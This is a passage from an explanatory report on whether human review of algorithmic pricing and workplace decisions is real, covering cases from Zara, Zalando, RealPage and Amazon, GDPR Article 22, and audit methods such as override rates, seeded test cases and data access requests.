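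She could look for such mistakes by spending another ten hours checking 300 prices drawn at random from the rest. This would probably reveal a widespread fault, because if one price in 100 is wrong, she has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. It would probably miss rare errors. If only 50 of the million prices are wrong, her chance of finding one is 1.5 per cent.

By the standards of the ICO's draft guidance and the Foodinho decisions, only the prices the analyst examines would receive human review. Spot checks and setting parameters are ways of supervising the software, but they don't involve a person in the remaining prices. This distinction has few legal consequences for yoghurt that costs the same for everybody, since the price isn't a decision about any particular person.

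If 12 of the analyst's 300 prices are wrong and she can correct only those 12, about 40,000 similar mistakes stay in the shops. She, or someone who reads her results, therefore needs the authority to change the limits or switch the software off.

### Zara's clearance sales

Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, gave its managers much more freedom than this. At the end of each season, one manager per country decides every week how far to reduce the prices of the remaining stock. In 2008 the company tested software that forecasts demand and recommends the prices expected to bring in the most revenue. Managers could overrule its recommendations. Clearance revenue rose by 5.8 per cent in the two pilot countries, and Zara introduced the tool elsewhere over the next few years.

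Zara's managers often overrode the software's price recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed 374,366 observations of pricing decisions from seven sales campaigns between 2010 and 2013. In the winter 2010 campaign, managers in countries where Zara owned the shops followed 61.0 per cent of recommendations. Managers of franchises, independent companies that run Zara shops in other countries, followed 46.4 per cent. When managers disagreed with the software, they more often chose a lower price than a higher one. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while the median decision was to cut it by 19.9 per cent.

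The managers' old method explains much of this. Before they had the software, they used reports that predicted when each group of products would sell out, and they cut the price if that date fell after the end of the sale. But selling out doesn't always bring in the most revenue. Selling 100 coats at €30 brings in €3,000, while selling 70 at €50 brings in €3,500 and leaves 30 unsold. In the data, the later the expected sell-out date, the more likely managers were to overrule the tool.

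Workload had opposite effects on overrides in the two groups. In countries with Zara's own shops, each additional price to set within a product group made an override 2.6 percentage points more likely, apparently because managers simplified their task by merging prices. Franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to override, perhaps because they left the harder problems to the software. The franchise result is statistically weak, but it suggests that the override rate is an unreliable measure of whether reviewers have too much to do, because overworked reviewers may override more or less depending on which shortcut they take.

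Zara then changed the screen twice. In summer 2011 it added the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise, which had no clear effect. In summer 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, so that managers could tell whether the current figure was good or bad. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the change among managers of Zara's own shops.

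Adherence rose most, by 15 points, among the managers who had followed the tool least, and fell by almost 5 points among those who had followed it most. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, since people with unusually high or low figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next, but that wouldn't explain the average increase. Zara changed the screen for everybody at once, and managers of its own shops had helped to design the changes, so those managers are an imperfect comparison group. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call this part of their results preliminary.

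The study is also weaker evidence about the cost of overrides than it appears, because it measures whether managers followed the software, not whether each departure lost money. The case for following the software rests mainly on the 2008 pilot, which Caro had reported with another colleague, and on better revenue in 2013, when adherence was higher. Some overrides may have been right. A manager who knew about a local holiday had a good reason to ignore a forecast that didn't include it.

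### Overrides that lost money, and some that did not

To judge whether an override was right, a company has to know what would have happened without it. An American car-parts retailer used a randomised trial to find this out. The trial concerned stock, not prices, but managers had a similar choice between their own judgment and a recommendation.

The retailer's software flagged poorly selling products for removal from shops. Its buyers rejected more than half of the flags. For 12 months, the retailer respected these overrides in some shops and ignored them in others chosen at random. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the trial covered more than 30,000 products.

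Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* that merchants' overrides of automated decisions about car parts reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. The overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent for products new to the market, but most car parts are not new to the market, so the losses on older products outweighed the gains.

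The buyers did better on new parts because they had information the software lacked. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually has it repaired by a dealer, who gets the parts directly from the manufacturer, so an independent retailer has almost no sales history for them. Buyers could ask their contacts at the manufacturers what the dealers were ordering, according to George Mason University. For a ten-year-old brake pad, the software already had the sales history, and the buyer's instinct mostly made the results worse.

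A retailer could respond by allowing overrides only for new products. A more recent experiment suggests that it could also let merchants adjust the forecasts its inventory algorithm uses to calculate stock. At a spare parts chain, such adjustments raised profits by 4.92 per cent compared with full automation, according to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025).

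The two experiments don't prove that people should correct an algorithm's inputs and leave its outputs alone, because the merchants were answering different questions in each. Both results fit that conclusion, and it is plausible because a buyer may know that demand for a part will double without being able to work out how many each shop should hold. Testing it would require an experiment that gives the same people both options for the same decision.

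The gains were also very uneven. The trial involved 24 merchants and 17,476 products. According to the appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, about 97 per cent of the improvement came from the fifth of products that had earned the highest gross margin (profit before overheads) in the previous year. The merchants' changes slightly reduced profits on products between the 20th and 40th percentiles. If the chain had asked for adjustments only in the top fifth, each merchant would have had about 146 products to consider instead of 728.

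Reviewing only the most important forecasts works well for products such as spark plugs, because a wrong forecast for an unimportant product costs very little. It would be a bad way to review decisions about people. An employer that reviewed dismissals only for its most profitable employees would save time, but a packer on the minimum wage has as much to lose as a sales director, and probably less money to live on while she contests the decision.

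### Zalando's experiments with blocking overrides

At Zalando, the German online fashion retailer, software sets prices by default and staff intervene where they disagree. The algorithm chooses a discount of between 0 and 70 per cent for each product and country, within limits such as a maximum weekly change. Category managers, who might specialise in something as narrow as men's outdoor sportswear, can propose a larger discount. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that these interventions accounted for about 7 per cent of daily prices and 15 per cent of revenue in the period studied.

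The category managers know about trends that are hard to put into data. But they propose the same discount for a product in every country, even if it is selling well in some of them. Pricing managers then approve or reject the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits the country and do not look at individual prices. Their approval would fail any test that required them to consider each case, even though the proposals they review were made by people.

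Zalando ran two randomised experiments on human interventions in pricing. In the first, on 32,000 products in 12 countries, it randomly blocked some of the interventions that a formula predicted would do badly, and profits rose where it blocked them. The second covered the company's whole range, with 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking all human interventions reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits. Interventions that the formula predicted would do well increased profits, so the company would have lost those gains if it had removed its category managers altogether.

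Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, but the random assignment makes their results more convincing than most companies' claims about their own tools. They conclude that a retailer should still let people intervene, but have software block the interventions likely to lose money.

Letting software reject a manager's correction based on its own predictions is sensible for pricing jackets, but it would be a serious problem for decisions about people. If an HR manager tries to keep an employee and the software rejects her correction because it predicts low productivity, she no longer has the authority to change the result, and her employer has reduced her review to a recommendation.

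### RealPage and the freedom to say no

In the retailers' experiments, the company that set the prices also decided how much freedom its managers had. The main American case on pricing software concerns a supplier that allegedly limited its customers' freedom.

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents for blocks of flats. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies to the case in January 2025. They alleged that RealPage recommended rents using competing landlords' confidential data, including data on new leases, renewal offers and expected vacancies, and that it designed the software so that competitors' prices would move together. According to Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, the complaint also alleged that RealPage discouraged landlords from setting prices independently.

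RealPage has maintained that landlords set their own rents and are free to reject its recommendations. This defence is important because a landlord who regularly disagrees with the software is still competing. But that freedom means little if landlords, like the warehouse manager who has to justify disagreement in writing, only have to make an effort when they reject a recommendation.

RealPage and the government announced a settlement, subject to court approval, on 24 November 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the terms, several of which concern landlords' ability to make their own decisions.

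| Part of the software | What the government objected to | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Recommendations based on competitors' confidential information | With narrow exceptions, only the landlord's own data and public data when the software calculates a rent |
| Automatic acceptance | A feature that puts recommended rents into effect without anyone approving each one | Each landlord sets the conditions for acceptance itself |
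| Price limits | A firm minimum but a flexible maximum, both based on competitors' data | The same flexibility in both directions, with the percentage set by the landlord |
| Rejection | Pressure towards accepting recommendations | RealPage may not prevent or impede overrides, and may not require or reward acceptance |

The third row shows why it matters who sets the limits. With a floor of $1,500 and a ceiling of $2,000, the alleged design could recommend $2,050 in a strong month but never $1,450 in a weak one. A landlord who reviewed only the exceptions might find that every recommendation followed the rules and not notice that the rules favoured higher rents.

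The settlement still allows automatic acceptance. A landlord may let the software raise or lower rents by, say, 3 per cent without checking, as long as it chose that figure itself. It may also accept every recommendation without reading any of them. Antitrust law concerns whether competitors decide independently, and a landlord can do that without paying attention to each recommendation. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, someone who is free to disagree but never considers the case has not made the decision.

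The ban on pressure also applies only to RealPage. The terms don't stop a landlord's regional director from criticising her leasing staff whenever they reject a recommendation. The company is therefore freer to reject recommendations than before, but the staff who know details such as whether a flat is above a noisy bar may not be.

Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) notes that RealPage faces no financial penalties under the settlement. A monitor is to check its compliance for three years, which could be extended by 18 months. The judgment would last seven years, though the government could end it after four. The government can also inspect the software's code, which should make a hidden preference for higher rents easier to find than examining the recommendations alone would. RealPage must also cooperate in the case against the remaining landlords.

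California's Assembly Bill 325, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, prohibits a business from coercing another into adopting a price recommended by a common pricing algorithm, meaning one that several businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. The law is not limited to rents. Its effect will depend largely on what courts consider coercion. A vendor clearly coerces customers if it threatens to cancel their contracts for rejecting its prices. It is less clear whether requiring a written reason for each rejection, but none for an acceptance, is coercion, because the reasons could also help to improve the recommendations.

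A rule against coercion is much easier to enforce than a duty to think carefully, because investigators can look for threats, discounts and awkward forms without having to work out what a manager was thinking. However, the rule does not cover the manager who is free to disagree but lacks the time or information to know when she should, which was the main difficulty in most of the hiring and staffing cases.

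### Amazon's price ceilings in Germany

Sellers on Amazon's German marketplace choose their own prices, but Amazon used statistical models to calculate a maximum for their offers. The software flagged offers above this maximum, and Amazon could remove them or stop displaying them prominently. A seller could still ask €24 for a lamp with a maximum of €20, but few customers would see the offer.

In February 2026 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, prohibited Amazon from controlling sellers' prices in this way except in special cases such as excessive pricing. Amazon objected that the decision would force it to show customers uncompetitive offers, and said it would appeal.

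The objection is a serious one, because RealPage's software allegedly pushed rents up, while Amazon's ceilings pushed prices down, and a customer who wants a lamp will hardly complain about paying €20. But Amazon also sells its own goods on the same marketplace. If the seller's costs are €21, the ceiling forces her to sell at a loss or be hard for customers to find, and Amazon, which calculated the ceiling, is one of the companies that benefit when she gives up.

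The authority based its decision on competition law, not on a lack of human review of the flagged offers, and adding reviewers would not have removed its objection. If an Amazon employee had examined the lamp for half an hour, confirmed that €24 was above the ceiling and hidden the offer, the seller would have lost just as much control over her price. Review could help her only if the employee was allowed to accept a good reason for the higher price, such as a five-year guarantee that the model had ignored.

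### Prices for individual consumers

None of the prices discussed so far was a decision about a particular consumer. Zara charged every customer in a country the same price for a coat, and Huelden and colleagues state that Zalando varies its prices by time and country but does not personalise them. A rent recommendation for a flat applies to whoever wants to live there. The rent may matter far more to a tenant than being refused a credit card, but the software has evaluated the flat and local demand rather than the tenant.

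Article 22 may apply when a company uses someone's personal data to set a price for her. Software that infers from her purchases, location or device that she is willing to pay more than her neighbour is profiling her. If nobody reviews the price, whether Article 22 applies usually depends on whether the price affects her significantly enough. Paying ten cents more for a yoghurt is not a significant effect. The European data protection authorities' guidelines give a clearer case, in which prohibitively high prices effectively bar someone from certain goods or services.

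Car insurance could meet that description. Suppose an insurer's software quotes one driver €600 a year and another €3,000 because of their shopping habits. If the second driver needs a car to get to work and other insurers charge about the same, the quote has much the same effect as a refusal. If a competitor offers her €650, the €3,000 quote is only an annoyance. The significance of a price therefore depends partly on what other insurers charge, and the insurer's software and its reviewer may both have little information about that.

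Setting a flat's rent can also become a decision about an individual when the lease is up for renewal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, one of RealPage's models predicts how likely a lease is to be renewed at a given rent. Suppose a landlord in Europe used such a prediction to charge one tenant €150 a month more than her neighbours because she has a child at the local school and is unlikely to move. She would have a good argument that the software had made a significant decision about her, since she would have to pay an extra €1,800 a year or lose her home.

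Many small differences are harder to judge. If a supermarket app gives one family smaller discounts than other customers, the family might pay €5 more on a €100 weekly shop, or €260 a year. No single price is significant, but for a poor family the total could be. Article 22 refers to "a decision", and it is debatable whether a year of personalised discounts counts as one decision or several thousand. Treating each discount as a separate decision would let a company avoid the rule by dividing a large disadvantage into small ones.

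Personalised prices are generated within seconds, so human review beforehand is seldom practical. Review on request can work for an insurance premium or a rent, provided the customer knows there is something to contest. EU consumer law helps a little by requiring online sellers to disclose that they have personalised a price through automated decision-making, but they need not include what other customers paid. A reviewer would need those prices, and the data that caused the difference, to judge whether the company should have charged the customer more than others.

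## Auditing whether the review was real

Any company whose software rejects applicants, suspends drivers or personalises prices has an incentive to say that a person made the decision. If that is true, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply in the EU, and neither do the British safeguards for automated decisions. The claim is easy to make, and the company holds most of the evidence that could disprove it, such as approval logs, training records and the reviewer's workload, while the person affected usually sees only the outcome.

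### Systems that companies call "decision support"

How companies label their systems affects the official statistics. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, only 1 per cent of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, though 10 per cent of large ones did. Many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" instead. The ICO's inference that truly automated decisions are rare, because many systems keep a person involved, holds only if companies have labelled their systems correctly, and its interviews about recruitment suggest that many employers have not.

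The figures for financial firms are even harder to interpret. The ICO cites a survey in which 55 per cent of these firms' AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent of those were fully autonomous. The survey must have defined "automated decision-making" more loosely than British law does. The law might treat some of the remaining 98 per cent as automated too, depending on how good the human reviews are, which the firms' own answers can't establish.

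Companies that use AI generally say they check its outputs. In another survey the ICO cites, 84 per cent said they checked automated outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking, and 2 per cent reported no oversight. The warehouse manager who approved 300 recommendations in six hours could also have truthfully said that she checked them.

New York City's law on hiring tools creates a similar incentive. It requires a published bias audit only for tools that substantially assist or replace discretionary decisions. An employer that believes its recruiters decide for themselves can conclude that its tool is exempt and publish nothing. An applicant who finds no audit on the employer's website cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is breaking the law.

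### Policies, logs and interviews

A written policy can show that reviewers have the authority to overrule the software, and training records can show that they were taught how it works. If a company has neither, that is strong evidence that its review was not real. Having both is much weaker evidence that the review was real, because trained reviewers with full authority can still approve every decision without reading it.

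An auditor can at least test whether a reviewer has the authority to overrule the software in practice. In an opinion piece for the Greek business site ot.gr, Matthaios Mantzios, a designer who helps draft European standards for the AI Act, suggests that companies trace a rejection to the point where it changes something. If clicking the reject button only records the reviewer's disagreement and the software's decision stands, she has no authority, even if company policy says she does.

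An approval log shows who pressed the button and when. It is more useful if it also records which documents the reviewer opened and what her screen showed at the time, since the software may have changed the score afterwards. If the log shows that the warehouse manager never opened the email about the hospital stay, the auditor can ask her whether she knew about it some other way, such as from a colleague. The auditor should also choose the cases to examine, because a company's own sample can leave out the automated decisions, as Foodinho's did.

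The time a reviewer spends on each case is more useful for ruling out a real review than for confirming one. If the log shows that she had a 600-word personnel file open for eight seconds, she did not read it, although she may have known the worker well enough to decide without it. If the file was open for ten minutes, she may have read it carefully or been away from her desk.

An average review time can make a review look better or worse than it was. The manager's average of 72 seconds per worker could mean that she spent 72 seconds on everyone, or that she spent 30 seconds on each of 290 simple cases and more than 21 minutes on each of the ten difficult ones, which is a much better use of six hours. An auditor therefore needs the time for each case, and should start with the cases where the software recommended something harmful and the reviewer agreed quickly.

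Written reasons are more informative if they contain something the software did not supply. "Performance below target" only repeats the score, while "Below target in weeks 12 and 13, when she was training two new packers" shows that the reviewer looked beyond it. An auditor could take 100 reasons and count how many mention a fact from outside the software's output. But reviewers can copy a good phrase from one case to the next, and a language model can now write a plausible reason for any decision, so the auditor also has to check some of the facts against the files.

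Many companies ask for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees. In the design Mantzios describes, approval takes one click, while rejection opens a second screen where the reviewer has to select a reason, explain it and sometimes send the case to somebody else for approval. He doesn't think most teams do this on purpose. The product team wants fewer steps, operations wants speed, and compliance wants a record of each rejection, all reasonable requests. Together they make rejecting much more work than approving. Asking for a one-sentence reason for either decision would remove most of the difference. At 30 seconds a sentence, this would add two and a half hours to the warehouse manager's review of 300 cases.

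The European hiring experiment suggests that interviews are a poor way to measure how much reviewers rely on software. They are better for learning about working conditions. A reviewer knows whether she has an hourly target, whether her manager has complained about her overrides, and which system she needs but cannot open. She is more likely to discuss these things with someone other than her manager. Asking her to go through last Tuesday's cases works better than asking whether she reviews carefully, because almost everybody will say yes.

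The outcomes of appeals are ambiguous. If 15 of the 300 warehouse workers appeal and nine succeed, the manager made mistakes, but nobody knows how many of the other 285 also had good grounds. If none succeeds, the original decisions may have been right, or the person hearing the appeals may approve every decision too. The auditor should check whether that person is the manager who made the original decisions. Successful appeals are most useful as test cases for other reviewers, because each is a real error with a known right answer.

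### What a 4 per cent override rate means

The override rate is tempting because it is a single number that software can calculate at no cost. It depends on three quantities, though, and the log contains none of them:

override rate = e·d + (1−e)·f

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the share of the wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of the right ones that she overrides by mistake. Her justified overrides are then e·d of all recommendations, and her mistaken ones are (1−e)·f.

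Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations from software. The first reviewer's software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and she catches 80 per cent of its errors without overriding any correct recommendations. The second reviewer's software is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, and this reviewer overrides 4 per cent of recommendations at random without reading them.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
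|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 | 8 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 0 | 32 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 10 | 224 |

Two reviewers can have identical override rates even though one leaves ten wrong decisions in place and the other leaves 224. A company that sets a minimum override rate to prove its reviewers are independent would make this worse, because a reviewer who is short of overrides can easily add a few at random.

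Checking whether the overrides were justified helps, but it does not show what share of the software's errors the reviewer caught. If all 40 of her overrides turn out to be right, e·d is 4 per cent and f is zero. She may have caught 80 per cent of the errors if the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, or only 10 per cent if it is wrong in 40 per cent.

To distinguish these possibilities, somebody has to recheck a sample of the approvals. In the table, each reviewer approved 960 recommendations, but about 1 per cent of the careful reviewer's approvals were wrong, against 20 per cent of the random reviewer's. A colleague who rechecked 100 approvals from each could expect to find about one error in the careful reviewer's sample and 20 in the random reviewer's. She should not know what the original reviewer decided, and she needs better information than the original screen provided. Otherwise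 she may overlook the same hospital stay.

A company should also calculate override rates separately for different groups. Respondents to a Dutch consultation on human intervention pointed out that reviewers may follow the software for some groups and use their own judgment for others, PPC Land reports. Suppose software recommends not inviting back 500 local workers and 500 migrant workers, and the manager overrides 40 of the recommendations about locals and none of those about migrants. Her overall override rate of 4 per cent may look reassuring, but the rate is 8 per cent for locals and zero for migrants. The difference does not prove discrimination, since the software may have made more mistakes about the locals, but the company should investigate the cause.

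### Planting cases with known answers

Seeded test cases measure d and f directly. The auditor places cases with a known right answer among the reviewer's ordinary work and records how she decides them. Some respondents in the Dutch consultation proposed similar control questions to stop reviewers from approving recommendations routinely.

Suppose the auditor plants 50 wrong recommendations and reviewers catch 35, or 70 per cent. With a sample this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 81 per cent, so reviewers could plausibly be missing anywhere from a fifth to nearly half of all errors. If the auditor planted 200 and reviewers caught 140, the interval would narrow to about 63 to 76 per cent, making the estimate about twice as precise for four times as much work.

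Mantzios advises companies to decide before the test what share of errors reviewers must catch, so that they don't see a result of 70 per cent and then decide that 70 per cent is enough. Companies should also decide how to treat uncertainty in the result. If reviewers must catch 60 per cent of errors, catching 35 out of 50 looks like a pass, but the true rate could still be below 60 per cent.

The auditor also has to plant correct recommendations because, as Mantzios points out, a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise look perfect. Even a low rate of wrong overrides can add more errors than the review removes. Suppose the reviewers who caught 35 of 50 planted errors also overrode two of 50 correct recommendations, or 4 per cent. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of ordinary cases, then in 1,000 cases they would catch 35 of the 50 errors but overturn 38 of the 950 correct recommendations.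 The company would end up with 53 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without any review.

The review may still be useful, because some errors do more harm than others. If the software recommends dismissals, the review saves 35 people from losing their jobs unfairly and mistakenly lets 38 keep jobs that the employer had a good reason to end. Many people would consider that a good trade-off. The estimate of two mistakes in 50 is also very uncertain, with an interval from about 1 to 13 per cent. But an auditor who tested only the wrong recommendations would have missed these mistakes and could not have weighed them against the catches.

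The results also depend heavily on how the auditor designs the cases:

- *The type of error.* A score of 79 beside a log that shows 97 tests whether the reviewer reads her screen. A hospital stay recorded in another system tests whether she looks beyond it. If she catches every error of one type and none of the other, an average of 50 per cent describes neither.
- *The frequency.* A reviewer who finds a mistake in every second case will soon start looking harder than usual. Fifty errors spread over 1,000 cases give a more realistic result than 50 errors in a special session of 100.
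- *The consequences.* A planted recommendation to dismiss somebody must never take effect, so someone outside the team needs a list of the test cases and has to stop them before the company acts.
- *The reviewers.* If five people each receive ten wrong recommendations, four of them might catch eight and the fifth only three. The total is still 35 out of 50, but most of the problem lies with one person's training, workload or screen.

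Invented cases work well in recruitment because the reviewer doesn't know the applicants. A warehouse manager would notice an invented worker immediately, so the auditor could instead use old cases from another site with the names changed. Successful appeals are a good source because they contain real errors, which may include some the auditor would not have thought of.

### When nobody knows the right answer

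Many decisions have no right answer for an auditor to check them against. Two fair managers can score the same year's work at 60 and 70 out of 100, and an auditor who declared 65 correct would only be adding a third opinion.

The facts behind a rating can be verified, though, so the auditor can plant an error in them and see whether the reviewer notices. For example, the auditor can attribute another worker's errors to an employee, fail to exclude the employee's sick leave from the calculation, or omit four hours of packing. This tests whether the reviewer checks the facts, but not whether she judges them fairly.

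An auditor can test how closely reviewers follow the software's score by changing the score and leaving the rest of the file alone. Suppose two similar groups of reviewers rate the same 40 employees. One group's files show a score of 50 for every employee, and the other's show 70. If the groups give average ratings of 52 and 69, a 20-point increase in the score has raised the ratings by 17 points. Some influence is reasonable, because a reliable score contains information. But a company could hardly claim that its managers form their own view if their ratings change almost as much as the score does.

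In the opposite test, the auditor keeps the score the same and adds a fact that should matter, such as a scanner that was broken for two days. If the ratings don't change, the reviewers either missed the fact or did not feel free to use it, and the auditor can ask them which.

Agreement between reviewers is a popular measure of quality, but it can mislead because two managers who both copy the software's score will agree perfectly. The auditor should therefore ask them to rate some employees before they see the score. If they agree on 60 per cent of employees without the score and 90 per cent with it, the software has probably made their ratings more alike, but the ratings they agree on may be wrong.

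### Methods that auditors have published

The most detailed of the published guides is *GPF-OCEX 5375 Guía de auditoría de determinados procesos automatizados* (2025), which ASOCEX, the association of Spain's regional public audit offices, approved on 1 December 2025. It covers automated procedures in the public sector, such as awarding subsidies by fixed rules. Auditors should check that the system keeps enough records to reconstruct each automated decision and stores the underlying data so that nobody can alter it. They should also check that the authority has named in advance who is responsible for programming, supervision, quality control and audit, and who answers for the decision if somebody contests it. The technical documents must still match the system, because programmers may have changed the system since its last approval.

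The guide is a useful model for record-keeping in private companies. A company that stores only the current score cannot later show what score a reviewer saw. Naming the person responsible for supervision in advance also prevents the company from assigning that responsibility to a convenient junior employee after something has gone wrong.

The guide does not explain how to audit a reviewer, because it mostly covers procedures in which no public employee is directly involved. Spanish authorities may not use such procedures for value judgments. The guide also excludes AI that can produce different results from the same data. When the rules are fixed, auditors can now recalculate every case instead of a sample. Recalculating the supermarket chain's penalties would catch arithmetic errors but not a skipped pallet.

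Before Spain's central government approves an automated procedure for managing public money, the law requires its internal auditors to examine the procedure and the authority to correct any serious deficiencies. The auditors can later suspend the software if it no longer meets its specifications. Most private audits lack these safeguards. The Spanish requirement resembles Green's proposal that agencies should prove that oversight works before they rely on it, except that the auditors examine the software and its controls. ASOCEX also cites a September 2025 judgment of Spain's Supreme Court that treats software used by public authorities as public information and ordered the government to give a citizens' foundation the source code of one program.

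The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 paper on human oversight focuses more on the reviewer. It lists conditions that give an auditor good questions to ask, but it doesn't set a threshold for passing. An auditor could use the Spanish document to decide which records a company should keep and the European one to decide what those records should contain about the reviewer.

*Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, by the London-based campaign group Privacy International, proposes that companies publish a register of every algorithm they use to manage workers. Each entry would list the reviewers' authority and training, the number of full-time-equivalent staff available for review, and the expected length of a review. With each decision, companies would also tell the worker whether it was fully automated, who reviewed it and what information the review was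 based on. A courier who lost her account would learn how long each team had spent on the case, and the job titles and relative seniority of the people involved.

The staffing figure is hard to exaggerate unnoticed, because workers and unions can compare it with the number of decisions. If a platform has ten full-time reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year, they can spend at most 24 minutes on each case when its software flags 40,000 workers a year, and at most 72 seconds when it flags 800,000. Privacy International's list doesn't include the number of cases, but it would be worth adding.

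A register still needs an auditor. In Privacy International's invented example for dismissals, ten trained reviewers overrode 10 per cent of cases "from 2021 to 2024", but the same entry dates the company's first use of the system to October 2023. This is surely a slip in an illustration, but it shows how easily a plausible figure can go unchecked. Even an accurate 10 per cent would have the same weakness as the 4 per cent in the table.

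Privacy International also wants workers, their representatives and public interest groups to be able to test the software themselves, for example on a separate copy with invented data. A union could use such a test to find out which workers the system flags, but not what the reviewers do with the flags.

### The cost of a proper review

In its impact assessment, the ICO calculates only one cost per organisation, £111 for reading the new guidance once. It expects a manager, at £35 an hour, to read the roughly 14,000 words in three hours and ten minutes. It admits that this is a low estimate for large organisations, where several teams will have to read the guidance. It also lists supplier checks, fairness tests, record keeping and requests from individuals as continuing costs, but does not estimate them. It argues that most of these come from the law and not from the guidance.

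At the same hourly rate, the warehouse manager's six hours of review cost roughly £210. At 12 minutes per worker, the 300 reviews would take 60 hours and cost about £2,100. The extra £1,890 is small compared with a season's wages for 300 people, but an employer that bought the software to save the manager's time would notice it.

An audit would add to the cost. Rechecking 100 approvals at 12 minutes each would take 20 hours and cost £700. A seeded test with 50 wrong and 50 correct cases would take the same amount of the reviewers' time. If each case took half an hour to prepare, preparation would add £1,750 and bring the cost of the test to £2,450, which is more than a proper review of all 300 workers would cost.

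An employer of this size is better off spending the money on the reviews, rechecking a few of them and leaving seeded tests to larger companies. For a platform with 40,000 flagged workers, the same £2,450 would cost about 6 pence per worker. Small employers in the same industry could also share test cases or ask their software vendor to prepare them, though a vendor has an interest in choosing errors that its customers will catch.

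Cost also explains why companies are unlikely to audit enough voluntarily. The ICO observes that when automated decisions go wrong, the delays, stress and unfair outcomes often fall on individuals, not on the organisations that use the systems. A company that finds 20 wrong dismissals must pay for both the audit and the corrections, so not auditing is cheaper unless a regulator or court is likely to find the errors anyway.

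### Access requests as evidence

Workers can do some of this checking from outside. The GDPR gives them a right to obtain the personal data a company holds about them, and they have used this right to prepare for court. A report by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes it as one of the few GDPR rights that authorities and courts enforce reasonably well in the workplace. The right helps most in countries where a claimant must prove her case but has no formal procedure for obtaining the other side's documents. When an Italian court first recognised a platform worker as an employee, the evidence included information the worker had obtained through an access request.

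One worker can learn little about the quality of a review from her own data, because she cannot compare it with anybody else's. But if 40 of the warehouse workers request their records through a union, the replies may include the time of each approval. If the manager approved all 40 within eight minutes, the union has strong evidence that the manager spent little time on them. The GDPR does not require the company to create notes that nobody wrote, so if no reasons are on file, a worker will learn only that none exist. Even that could help her in court, because the company has to demonstrate that it complied.

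The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would limit the use of data access requests to check whether a review was real. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, companies could refuse a request or charge a fee if they believed the person was exploiting her rights for purposes other than data protection. A worker who requests her review log to challenge her dismissal has such a purpose, and the company she wants to sue would be the first to judge her motives.

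According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*, the Commission is proposing this to reduce administrative burdens by at least 25 per cent for all companies and 35 per cent for small and medium-sized ones, and to protect companies from abuse of the right of access. It estimates that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* summarises the explanatory memorandum, in which the Commission notes that people see the current rules as an obstacle to Europe's competitiveness in AI and insists that personal data and fundamental rights will remain protected.

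A former manager's request can burden an employer, who might have to search ten years of emails and edit them to protect colleagues. If this takes 40 hours at £35 an hour, it costs the employer £1,400, and a claimant's lawyer may make the request mainly to encourage a settlement. The cost of searching emails is a weaker reason for withholding a review log, however, because a well-designed system can export one worker's entries in a few minutes.

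### Testing the limits on past cases

Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025) calls the proposal a nearly verbatim copy of industry lobbyists' demands. Even if this is accurate, it doesn't prove that the rule is bad, since lobbyists can be right about a burden. Ponce Del Castillo's *The Digital Omnibus* describes the package as deregulation that shifts costs onto workers and society.

The Commission had not carried out an impact assessment of the package. Ponce Del Castillo, who works for the European Trade Union Institute, and Thomas Le Bonniec later took four cases in which workers had won in court or regulators had acted against employers, and asked what would have happened under the proposed rules. In one case, six Uber drivers had requested their data, along with information about how the platform matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam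 Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose some of this and reached a similar decision against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Under the proposal, the companies could have argued that the drivers were collecting evidence for an employment dispute. The drivers might have had to make narrower requests, contest refusals and pay for legal help before they saw any data.

The researchers also applied the proposal to the case of the four Uber drivers accused of fraud. They argue that it would have strengthened Uber's position, because Uber could have claimed that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even though people could have made the decisions.

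This test identifies plausible ways for companies to resist, but it is a legal argument about cases the researchers chose because workers or regulators had succeeded. These cases can show what workers might lose, but not how often employers receive abusive requests. The researchers also work on behalf of an institute with close ties to trade unions. Uber's main defence in the fraud case was that people had made the decisions, so a broader exception for automated decisions would have given it an alternative argument without strengthening that defence. Uber would still have had to let drivers contest the result.

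The broader exception might even make some companies more honest, because a company that can lawfully let software decide has less reason to pretend that a person did. It would still have some reason to claim a review, since it would have to explain the decision and provide human intervention on request.

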